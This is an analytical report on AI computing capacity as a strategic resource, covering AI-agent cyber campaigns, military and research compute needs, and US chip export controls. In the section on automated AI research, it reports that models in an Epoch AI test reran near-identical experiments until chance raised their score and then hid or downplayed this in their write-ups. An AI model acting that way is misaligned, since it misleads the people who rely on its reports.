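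A larger campaign followed in October 2026, when a Chinese espionage group that the US security company CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda began using a system of agents that ran mostly on DeepSeek. Within 11 days, the group had attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries and US defence companies, according to *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026). CrowdStrike confirmed activity inside nine of the organisations. In one intrusion, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens.

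The whole campaign probably needed few chips, perhaps no more than a few dozen accelerators. If the model used 37 billion parameters per token, as DeepSeek-V3 does, one H100 running at peak speed could process all 1.4 billion tokens from scratch in about 15 hours. Even if each of the 200 targets had required that many tokens, 11 H100s could have processed them at peak speed in 11 days. Actual chips run well below their peak, and this estimate leaves out attention and generating output, but prefix caching would avoid most of the input processing.

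Other groups with no known state sponsor use similar tools. In November 2026 Google described what it believes is the first cyberattack without human involvement at any stage. The hackers spoke Russian, but Google did not name a state (Otto, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, 2026). Google also found a China-linked group building an automated system, probably for espionage. Another campaign reportedly used 44 agents against targets in Japan (The Hacker News, *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets*, 2026). In December the FBI warned of attacks by AI agents on government and critical infrastructure (The Hacker News, *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government*, 2026).

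Defenders may need fast agents to respond. Zorz also describes an attack on educational institutions by Chinese-speaking operators, whom the security company Kaspersky did not link to any known group. Their agent secured its foothold and surveyed the machine in two minutes. A few days later, it spread to other machines and copied a database in less than an hour. A defending agent that took 12 minutes to investigate, like the 50-step example at 48 tokens per second, would be too slow for the first stage but could interrupt the second. At 1,000 tokens per second, it would almost keep up with the first stage.

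The intruders took three to four days to gain full control of the network, so noticing them on the first day would have helped the defenders more than a faster chip. Automated attacks may be easier to notice, since Google found that they sacrifice stealth for speed and leave many traces. Automated attacks also give defenders less time to install security fixes. After the developers of PHP, a programming language for websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days, although most did not work.

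### Does more computing capacity give an armed force an advantage?

Military demand seems small beside commercial demand. If one in twenty of GenAI.mil's 1.7 million users ran an agent at the same moment, there would be 85,000 agents running. They would need about 1,500 GB300 chips at the rate Artificial Analysis measured, 57.5 background agents per chip. With 119,000-token contexts and a speed of 37 tokens per second, they would need about 14,000 H200s, which is still far fewer chips than xAI's Colossus holds. The department's 2027 budget request for Maven and a related system is $2.3 billion, about 2% of Nvidia's data centre revenue for one quarter.

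Limits on the total number of chips in a country may therefore barely affect its armed forces. If China had half as many accelerators, its government could still supply the PLA first, leaving commercial users with the shortage. This would be costly, since CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) reports that chip production already limits how fast US companies can expand. But it would not stop a hacking campaign that needs a few dozen chips.

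McFaul and Bresnick reply that the PLA depends on commercial AI models. Companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba develop China's most capable models, often on US-designed chips, and the PLA then adopts the models. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* also found that nearly three-quarters of 338 PLA suppliers of AI-related goods and services reported no state ownership. Hegseth's strategy similarly relies on hundreds of billions of dollars of private investment in computing.

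If controls slow Chinese AI companies, they should slow the PLA too, even if it never buys a restricted chip. This argument supports limiting the chips that train models more than the chips that run agents. How much it matters also depends on how much a better model improves military results, which the tenders cannot show.

A crisis could raise demand for agents far above peacetime levels. A government might want them to search every intercepted message, defend every important network and test thousands of plans at once. A million agents with long histories would need about 160,000 H200s even at moderate speed. To run that many, the government would have to take over commercial chips, and the total number of chips in the country would limit how many agents it could run.

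The Pentagon could not quickly shift to commercial computing capacity, because secret data has to stay on secure systems. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* reports that a shortage of classified computing already delays or prevents AI adoption. Software is another obstacle. Maven relied on Anthropic's models until a contract dispute in 2026 led the Pentagon to order their removal from its suppliers' products. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that connecting other models to classified systems took a lot of work. The PLA may find it easier to use commercial capacity for some tasks. WireScreen found a contract worth about $2.8 million under which a PLA logistics force rents GPU time from a commercial provider.

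Neither the US nor the Chinese government publishes how many accelerators its armed forces use or how many they would want in a war. US forces processed many targets quickly in the war in Iran, but this doesn't establish how much having more agents helps, because they were fighting a much weaker opponent and also had better aircraft, satellites and weapons. A contest between two armed forces with similar weapons and very different numbers of agents would be a better test, but there is no public record of one.

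## Does more computing capacity give a country an advantage?

More accelerators probably give a country an advantage, because they let it run more agents, test more research ideas and give its models more practice in training. The size of that advantage is much harder to estimate. The United States and China both seem to have enough chips to train a leading model, so the benefit of having more comes mainly from doing more research before that training and running more agents after it.

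### The argument for a strategic resource

The argument that accelerators are a strategic resource has four premises: the chips are scarce, they are hard to replace, almost every part of the economy can use them, and their benefits accumulate, because a country that is ahead can use its lead to move further ahead. The scarcity is well documented. The premise that benefits accumulate has the least evidence but matters most, because without it a country with three times as many chips would only run three times as many agents.

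In CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Barath Harithas proposes computing power as the main measure of US-China competition. Using data from SemiAnalysis, he projected that the United States would have 14.3 million accelerators at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, not counting smuggled chips or capacity rented abroad. He adds that the real gap is wider because the US chips perform better.

That is true of arithmetic, but less so of running agents. About 1.9 million of the Chinese total were chips such as the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The H20 is slow at arithmetic but reads memory at 4 terabytes per second, faster than an H100. Harithas also compares 8,840 exaflops (an exaflop is a billion billion operations per second) at five US companies with a target of 300 exaflops for China's national computing network. The thirtyfold ratio is unreliable because the US figure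 assumes 8-bit numbers and the sparsity mode described earlier, while the Chinese target may refer to more precise arithmetic.

Harithas thinks national totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips for one company to match the best US models. He judged that China could already match clusters of 100,000 GPUs. But he expected a single leading model to need millions of GPUs by 2030, and thought a mix of smuggled, modified and domestic chips would then no longer be enough.

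### How chips differ from oil

Oil is the usual example of a strategic resource, but chips differ from it because they work for years instead of being used up. An oil embargo hurts a country when its reserves run out. A country that can't buy new chips can keep using its old ones, so the effect comes slowly. In *Ban the H20*, Somala estimates the delay at one to two years, and longer for chips that run agents. He formerly worked for the US House committee on the Chinese Communist Party and was arguing for tighter controls.

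Stored oil also stays useful, whereas stockpiled chips fall behind newer ones. Somala estimates that a GPU one generation old still delivers 60% to 70% of current performance when running models, because memory bandwidth has improved only about 1.6-fold every two years. Bandwidth has grown faster in recent Nvidia chips. The H100, from 2022, has 42% of the bandwidth of its successor, the B200, and 17% of the bandwidth of Rubin, which was new in 2026.

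Countries can also rent computing across borders, because the output is easy to transmit. A million agents writing 50 tokens per second produce about 200 megabytes of text per second, which a single optical fibre can carry. A country can therefore benefit from accelerators it doesn't own, as Chinese companies did until the United States restricted the practice in 2026. But rented chips are unreliable in a crisis because the host can cut off access at once, whereas a country that imports oil keeps what it has already received.

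### More agents at work

A company with more chips can serve more customers and spend the revenue on more chips. In the earlier calculation, each chip in a server of eight H200s produced 1,160 tokens per second, or about 100 million a day, for agents running at 200 tokens per second each. If customers paid $1 per million tokens, a price chosen only for illustration, the chip would earn about $37,000 a year at full load. Ali and colleagues give server prices that work out to $37,500 to $75,000 per chip, so each chip would pay for itself in one to two years, ignoring electricity, buildings and staff.

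At half load, the chips would take two to four years to pay for themselves, and by then newer chips would probably have pushed prices down. Revenue therefore pays for rapid growth only if customers keep the chips busy. US companies are well placed to keep theirs busy, since CNAS found that chip production, rather than demand, already limits their expansion.

The owner of the chips gets this revenue, but a German manufacturer that rents agents from a US provider may gain as much output as an American manufacturer would. For deployment, a country's access to computing therefore matters more than the number of chips on its territory, at least while the provider is willing to sell.

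Agents also have to be good enough to employ. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, where she works. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, met the group's standard for its employees. Until models meet that standard, people have to check each agent's work, so doubling the number of chips won't double the useful work.

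### AI research by AI

If agents could do AI research, a developer could run them on its chips to find better methods, which would let the same chips do more. Evidence from 2026 suggests that better methods have recently contributed more to AI progress than larger training runs have, but that finding those methods takes a lot of computing.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Pretraining is the first stage of training, and the loss measures how badly a model predicts text. The Chinese technology publication 机器之心 (2026), in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, reports his conclusion that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. It also reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier,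 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that number in a single run.

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second at its peak, and Somala says training achieves 30% to 50% of that. At 40%, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 29,000 H100s 100 days. China has far more chips than that. Kaplan's figures are therefore evidence against Harithas's expectation that one model will soon require too many chips for China to compete.

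Kaplan calls computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since experiments, synthetic data (training text written by models) and reinforcement learning all use large amounts of it. The final training run may use little computing compared with the search for a good training method.

The disclosure covers only "most" models, so Anthropic's strongest ones may have used more computing, as Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic also has commercial interests, since it competes with OpenAI and Chinese developers. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), it used the figures to argue for a lower regulatory threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which its co-founder Sam McCandlish says may affect Anthropic more than most developers.

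OpenAI had published a record of its own pretraining loss two weeks earlier. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed it for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The loss, measured on OpenAI's code, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

Better methods and larger training runs both lower the loss, so that acceleration does not show whether ideas or chips were responsible. A pseudonymous LessWrong user, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that two years of ordinary human research produced results all at once, after a period in which OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining and left computing capacity unused. This fits the observation in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, that pretraining barely improved in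 the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Mowshowitz also reports a suspicion, which he doubts, that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact.

### How far chips limit research

METR also studied research at Anthropic directly in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), METR attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration to AI itself. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half. He reasons that faster researchers have more ideas to test, so Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to expand its research computing as well.

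He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which:

research progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45

If AI doubled the labour and computing stayed the same, progress would be about 1.46 times as fast. Progress would be twice as fast only if computing doubled too. The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much a shortage of chips slows a country's progress. The middle column of the table assumes both countries have equally good human researchers. The last column assumes agents do all the research and their number is proportional to the number of chips.

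| Research computing, compared with the rival | Pace with human researchers | Pace with only agents |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 73% | 50% |
| One third | 61% | 33% |
| One tenth | 35% | 10% |

If AI automated research, chips would matter much more, because they would run the AI researchers as well as their experiments. But the exponents describe progress within a company and may not hold for a country.

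Agents are not yet close to replacing researchers. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), by Owen and Bye of Epoch AI, describes a test in which two models each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a training method. They tried to match the improvement that human researchers had achieved by having an AI learn from its own earlier mistakes, a method the models had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 35% of the human gain on a generous reading, and 15% after adjusting for slower training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

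Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups hid or downplayed this. A person would have to check every result, so more chips would also require more human checking. Two newer models had probably seen the human paper during training and still failed to match it, which suggests that carrying out ideas is a bottleneck, as well as coming up with them.

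However, the test covered only one task, with a small computing budget. The run of 10²⁶ operations described above would take about 69 million H100-hours, roughly 23,000 times what each model received. The test is good evidence that these agents couldn't work alone, but it provides little evidence about what they add to a team of human researchers with a large cluster.

### Training that consists of running agents

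In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, software scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what worked. If the task is to repair a program, each attempt is an agent run, with the same long contexts and tool calls as a run for a paying customer. Generating these attempts is inference, so inference makes up much of this training.

Its contribution is clearest in models with similar pretraining. The table combines OpenAI's loss figures with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. Both sets of figures come from 机器之心's account.

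| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, o1 and o3, GPT-4.5 had the best pretraining, but it scored below the two reasoning models, o1 and o3. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. The timing of progress across the industry is consistent with this. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index grew almost twice as fast from April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared.

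Reinforcement learning may also explain some of what METR attributed to AI researchers. In a recent comment in the LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's rate of progress doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did not double until late 2025. Coding agents were too weak to explain OpenAI's speedup. Large-scale reinforcement learning could explain both speedups if Anthropic adopted it later than OpenAI.

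Counting operations understates how many chips this training needs. Somala says GPUs use only about 10% of their peak arithmetic speed when they generate tokens, compared with 30% to 50% in conventional training. If a developer used 10²⁶ operations entirely to generate tokens, it would need about 116,000 H100s for 100 days, compared with 29,000 for conventional training.

Low latency is also valuable in training, even though no user is waiting for an answer, because a model has to learn from one round of attempts before it starts the next. With the 50-step task from the earlier example, 1,000 rounds would take 8.4 days at 48 tokens per second and 1.5 days at 1,000, not counting the time for the learning itself. With 500-step tasks, they would take 84 days at the slower speed and 15 at the faster one. Developers can save some of this time by starting new attempts before the slowest old ones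 finish, though the model then learns partly from the output of an older version.

Restrictions or shortages that affect agents therefore affect training too, and vice versa. If a government tries to slow a rival's training by restricting only chips with fast arithmetic, the rival can still do much of its reinforcement learning on chips like the H20, which is part of Somala's case against the H20. If the government restricts memory bandwidth to limit the rival's use of agents, it also slows the training of the rival's next model. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory likewise limits both agents and training. Within a company, each chip that serves customers is unavailable for training.

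Many laws still assume that pretraining is the main way to make models stronger. Caputo (2025) questioned this assumption early on in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. Kaplan warns that limiting only pretraining would push developers towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning.

### Do better algorithms make up for fewer chips?

DeepSeek revived this question in January 2025 with R1, a reasoning model that it offered for about 4% of the price of OpenAI's o1. Somala credits R1 with running costs 27 times lower than o1's. He calculates that a country with one-fifteenth of its rival's hardware but thirty times the efficiency could run twice as much inference. The figure of 27 is close to the price ratio, so it probably includes OpenAI's profit margin. The calculation also assumes that the rival doesn't copy the more efficient methods, although DeepSeek published them.

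Rhodium Group, a research firm that specialises in China, expected in its early 2025 analysis *Silent Saboteurs* that US companies would adopt DeepSeek's techniques and use the savings to build more powerful models. On this view, better algorithms make every chip more valuable, so the country with more chips still benefits more. DeepSeek has said that limited access to GPUs was a significant obstacle, and this carries some weight because the company had a reason to stress its ingenuity instead.

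Some methods improve efficiency more in larger training runs, which favours the country with more chips. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which mixture-of-experts designs raise efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small training run and by a factor of 4 in one 100,000 times larger. Davidson thinks such effects barely distort companies' estimates of their own progress, because their runs grow only modestly between measurements. The effect could be greater between two countries with a large and lasting gap in computing capacity.

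The faster algorithms improve, the sooner a country with fewer chips can match its rival's models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025), a study funded by Google DeepMind, estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a country with a third of its rival's training computing could match a given model about seven months after the rival. The rival's methods would also have improved by then, so the country would remain about seven months behind.

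Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found slower gains. They trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it a further 3.7 times as efficient. Together, these gains amount to about 1.9-fold a year, which would lengthen the seven months to 21. However, their largest runs used only 10¹⁹ operations, and the study left out reinforcement learning.

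New methods may also spread less freely than DeepSeek's did. Anthropic said its redactions from METR's report protected "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If methods are that valuable, a country might lose more of its advantage from leaked research notes than from a shipment of smuggled chips.

### Other limits on the advantage

A country needs electricity to run its chips. If each of the 14.3 million accelerators in Harithas's projection drew as much power as one in an NVL72 rack, they would need about 26 gigawatts, before cooling. Many of them are older and draw less, but even half that amount would take about 13 very large power stations. Rhodium Group lists a huge expansion of the power supply among the assumptions behind US policy. Harithas suggests that China could hide large clusters at aluminium smelters or in industrial parks near dams. Such sites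 also have the power connections that new data centres need. A country with plenty of electricity can make some use of inefficient chips that would be too costly to run elsewhere.

Slower or scattered chips may be enough for most of the work. An Lin, a researcher at Alibaba Cloud, has said that many of China's supposed 10,000-GPU clusters are separate groups, spread over several sites or made up of different GPU models. Alibaba Cloud competes with the owners of such clusters to sell computing capacity. Somala concludes that these chips are poorly suited to training a leading model but can still run agents. The earlier calculations support this, since eight linked chips can serve hundreds of agents at moderate speed. Such clusters would be a greater handicap in reinforcement learning and automated research, where each round has to wait for the previous one to finish.

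Somala fears that a small lead in inference could still become decisive, because research agents would improve the software that runs more research agents. Whether this happens depends on what Davidson calls r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. In his simplest model, if r is above 1, doubling the research effort more than doubles efficiency. The better software then does more research on the same chips, so progress accelerates, and a six-month lead would represent a growing gap in capability. If r is below 1, each improvement leads to a smaller one, progress slows, and the country behind can narrow the gap. Davidson wants AI companies to repeat their efficiency measurements with training computing held constant and publish the results, so that outsiders can estimate r.

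## What do US export controls restrict?

US export controls restrict AI chips mainly by how fast they calculate, although an agent's speed depends more on how fast the chip reads memory. For more than a year, Nvidia could therefore sell China a chip that ran a single agent faster than the restricted H100. A January 2026 rule added a limit on memory bandwidth, but the newest rule, which covers chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, is based only on arithmetic performance.

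### How a control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. An exporter that wants to ship a server of H100s to a Chinese cloud company first looks up the server's classification. BIS lists powerful chips under 3A090 and computers that contain them under 4A090.

Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the chip's classification and its destination. A chip classified under 3A090 needs a licence for any country in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. The requirement also depends on where the buyer is headquartered, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia can't order H100s without a licence. BIS restated the headquarters requirement in May 2026 because exporters had asked whether it still applied after BIS stopped enforcing a later rule that had moved it to another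 part of the regulations (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026, *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*).

A licence requirement allows exports that BIS approves. BIS judges applications by a published review policy, which for most advanced chips bound for China is a presumption of denial that few exporters try to overcome. Under the milder case-by-case policy, officials weigh each application on its merits. BIS can therefore open or close a market by changing the review policy, without changing the classification or the licence requirement.

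The foreign direct product rule extends US jurisdiction to goods made abroad with certain US technology, software or equipment. Most Nvidia chips are made in Taiwan, but BIS can restrict them even if they never enter the United States, because practically every advanced chip factory uses US machines. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes how BIS extended this jurisdiction to more foreign-made goods in December 2024.

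### Total processing performance

BIS measures a chip's arithmetic by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation

A multiplication and an addition count as two operations. The H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. It performs half as many 16-bit operations per second, but each uses twice as many bits, so the result is the same. If a chip's number formats give different results, BIS uses the highest. It ignores the sparsity mode described earlier, which would double the figure.

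TPP does not account for memory. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 and therefore the same TPP of 15,832, but it reads memory 43% faster and can run a single agent 43% faster.

### Slower links, then less arithmetic

The first rule, issued in October 2022, required a licence for chips that had both fast arithmetic and fast links to other chips. It covered chips that scored at least 4,800 on essentially the same measure as TPP and whose links together carried at least 600 gigabytes per second. This included Nvidia's A100, which scored 4,992 and had links totalling exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

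Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with slower links between chips but the same arithmetic speed. Somala points out that Chinese companies had stockpiled H800s by the time BIS restricted those chips.

Slower links between chips have little effect on running agents. When several chips share the 70-billion-parameter model, each exchange for one agent's token involves about 16 kilobytes. The H800, at 400 gigabytes per second, sends this in 0.04 microseconds, a small fraction of the 1.5 microseconds that Davies and colleagues assumed for the whole exchange. Slower links affect training more because the chips must exchange far more data.

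In October 2023, BIS dropped link speed from its test (*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). Any data centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, including the A800 and H800. BIS also introduced performance density, which is TPP divided by the processor's area in square millimetres. Without it, a manufacturer could have cut a restricted chip in half and sold customers twice as many. Half an A100 would have a TPP of about 2,500, under the 4,800 threshold, but its performance density would still be 6.0, above the limit of 5.92 that BIS set for chips with a TPP of at least 1,600.

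A second tier covered weaker chips. They needed a licence if their TPP was at least 2,400 and their density at least 1.6, or if their TPP was at least 1,600 and their density at least 3.2.

The H20 falls just below these limits. Nvidia disabled most of the arithmetic capacity of the H100's large processor, which left 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The H20's TPP is therefore 2,368, or 32 points under the limit, and its density is about 2.9. It did not fall under 3A090, so Nvidia could sell it to most Chinese customers without a licence. Neither test included memory, and Nvidia gave the H20 more memory than the H100 has.

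### The H20 as a chip for agents

The H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory, 16 more than the H100, and reads it at 4 terabytes per second, about 20% faster. With the 70-gigabyte model from the earlier examples, it can generate at most 57 tokens per second for a single agent, compared with 48 on the H100. Somala reports that the H20 has a 20% higher peak speed, which matches the difference in bandwidth, and 25% less delay between tokens at small batch sizes. Bandwidth alone would cut the delay by only 16%, so the 25% figure may come from different test conditions.

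The H20's weak arithmetic slows prefill, the processing of input. The median coding step in the records of Zhu and colleagues added 875 input tokens and generated 214 output tokens. For the same model with a short context, the H20 needs at least 0.41 seconds to process that input, compared with 0.06 on the H100. But it generates the output in 3.7 seconds, compared with 4.5 on the H100, so it still finishes the step slightly sooner.

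The H20 is a good chip for running a few fast agents but a poor one for large batches, unless other chips handle prefill. Eight H20s have enough memory for 266 agents with contexts of 16,000 tokens, and enough bandwidth to write about 42 tokens per second for each. At that speed, each agent would finish a median step about every five seconds, ignoring tool time. But prefill for all those steps would require 2.7 seconds of arithmetic every second, so the server could not keep up. Eight H100s could hold 217 agents at the same speed and would need only a third of a second of arithmetic for prefill every second.

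Somala called the H20 a significant gap in the controls, and for low latency he was right.

### The first limits on bandwidth

BIS first restricted memory by its bandwidth in December 2024, in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). HBM now needs a licence if it delivers more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. All HBM in production at the time exceeded this limit, so the rule made it harder for Chinese companies to build their own accelerators. The control covers HBM sold separately, but not HBM already packaged with a processor if the package's main function is processing, so the H20 remained legal.

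On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link bandwidth or a combination of the two, according to a company filing (NVIDIA, 2025). The government said the chips risked ending up in a supercomputer. Nvidia expected a $5.5 billion charge.

This restriction came in a notice to one company rather than in a published regulation, so outsiders had to work out its limits. TrendForce (2025) relayed reports that Intel had told customers its chips would need a licence if they had a memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second, a link bandwidth of at least 1,100, or a combined bandwidth of at least 1,700. If these numbers are right, the government set the memory limit at about a third of the H20's bandwidth. A chip at that limit could generate only 20 tokens per second with the 70-gigabyte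 model, too slow for most interactive work unless an operator linked several chips together.

The policy lasted about three months. In late July 2025, the Trump administration signalled that it might allow H20 sales as part of a trade truce with China, according to Fortune (2025).

| Date | What needed a licence for China | Notable chip affected | Chip still allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Fast arithmetic combined with fast links | A100, H100 | A800, H800 |
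| October 2023 | Fast arithmetic, or dense arithmetic | A800, H800 | H20 |
| December 2024 | HBM sold separately | None | H20 |
| April 2025 | High memory or link bandwidth | H20 | Chips with much lower bandwidth |

### The January 2026 rule

On 15 January 2026, BIS implemented President Trump's decision to allow H200 sales to China with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Exporters still need a licence, but BIS now reviews applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. DRAM is the kind of memory used in HBM and in ordinary computers. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year.

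The rule names two chips that qualify, the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The limits seem to have been set to fit the AMD chip, which has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's B200 far exceeds both limits.

To get the milder review, an applicant has to meet several conditions:

- **US supply.** Exports may not delay orders from US customers or take up factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for them.
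- **Volume.** The TPP of all the units of a product sent to China may not exceed 50% of the TPP of the units shipped to US customers since the product's launch.
- **Testing.** A laboratory with its headquarters in the United States, and no stake in the deal, has to confirm the chip's specifications before export. It may test a sample from each batch.
- **Customer checks.** The buyer has to screen its own customers and describe its physical security. Military and intelligence users may not have access, even remotely.

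The volume cap allows large exports of a chip that sells well in the United States, and it rises with each further US sale. If Nvidia had shipped a hypothetical one million H200s to US customers, it could seek licences for 500,000. By the earlier estimate of 160,000 H200s per million agents, these could run about three million agents with 119,000-token histories at 37 tokens per second.

However, the cap for a chip designed only for China is zero, because the cap is half of the chip's US sales and it has none. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026) notes that the chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule appeared. Nvidia therefore can't design a new chip for China that falls just below the limits, as it did with the H20.

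Because of the testing requirement, chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the United States on their way to China. Shipments from any other country still face a presumption of denial, as do sales to Chinese companies' data centres outside China. Under the January rule, a Chinese company therefore had a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Beijing than for one in Kuala Lumpur. BIS can see which chips leave the United States, but inspecting a building in Beijing is harder than inspecting one in Malaysia.

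Some of the customer checks cover models as well as chips. If a Chinese cloud company buys H200s, the applicant has to verify that the company and its customers will not share the weights of models trained on those chips with anyone not listed in the application, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop those customers from publishing the models as open-weight, as DeepSeek and Alibaba do with theirs. They also may not give military users remote access to the models. This addresses McFaul and Bresnick's point about the PLA's reliance on commercial AI. But BIS would struggle to prove which chips had trained a given model, and the condition does not affect models trained on other hardware.

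### What the bandwidth limit means for speed

At the limit of 6,500 gigabytes per second, a chip that reads 70 gigabytes of weights for each token could write at most 93 tokens per second for a single agent with a short context. The table compares this speed with those of the chips discussed so far.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Maximum tokens per second, 70 GB model |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 GB/s | 57 |
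| H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 GB/s | 48 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 GB/s | 69 |
| MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 GB/s | 86 |
| January 2026 limit | 21,000 | 6,500 GB/s | 93 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 GB/s | 114 |

The B200's TPP is 71% above the limit, but it generates tokens only 23% faster than a chip at the limit would. The extra speed would make little difference to an agent. In the 50-step example with 100 seconds of tool time, going from 93 to 114 tokens per second would shorten the task from 423 seconds to 363.

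An operator can also make up for lower memory bandwidth by using more chips. Five H200s have the same combined memory bandwidth as three B200s. The January rule requires applicants to report a chip's link bandwidth but doesn't limit it, so Chinese buyers can link H200s into servers of eight, as US companies do. Eight H200s could write almost 550 tokens per second for one agent, not counting delays between chips. The memory bandwidth limit therefore makes fast agents more expensive in China, because each one needs more chips, but it doesn't cap their speed.

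Newer chips will widen the gap. A Rubin GPU has a bandwidth of about 20 terabytes per second, which is three times the limit. An operator would need four or five H200s to match that.

### Chips without DRAM

A chip that keeps the model's weights in SRAM, on the processor itself, has no DRAM bandwidth. The rule defines total DRAM bandwidth as the rate at which data moves between the chip and separate memory chips, whether in the same package or outside it. Groq's first chip has no DRAM, so its bandwidth under the rule is zero, even though it reads its SRAM at 80 terabytes per second, twelve times the limit.

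Groq's chip must also have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000. Groq lists 750 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 6,000. That is high enough to need a licence for China, but the chip would meet both technical conditions for case-by-case review. Cerebras advertises 125,000 trillion operations per second for the wafer in its CS-3, which gives a TPP of about two million if these are 16-bit operations. Even if that figure counts sparsity, the wafer would exceed the limit many times over.

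Other conditions make this gap smaller than it looks. The Groq 3 entered full production seven months after the rule appeared, too late to qualify. The older chip could qualify, but China could receive at most half as much computing power from it as US customers had bought. A buyer would also need about 300 of the older chips just to hold the 70-gigabyte model. BIS does not publish licence applications, so it is hard to know whether anyone has applied.

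The definition of DRAM bandwidth also excludes memory that a chip reaches over an external link. That memory counts towards link bandwidth, which has no regulatory limit. The exclusion has little practical value today because these links are much slower than HBM in current GPUs. Later designs could change that, but they would not qualify for the January policy, which requires earlier US sales.

### Renting chips in other countries

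Chinese companies could rent restricted chips abroad until November 2026 because BIS had concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes these opinions.

The remote access rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, which a presidential order requires of federal agencies. BIS took the unusual step of announcing in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release.

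The rule controls the chips and still does not treat renting as an export. A supplier needs a licence to ship them to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will provide a significant volume of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another D:5 country. If the data centre takes on such customers later, it has to get a licence itself. BIS reviews these applications case by case.

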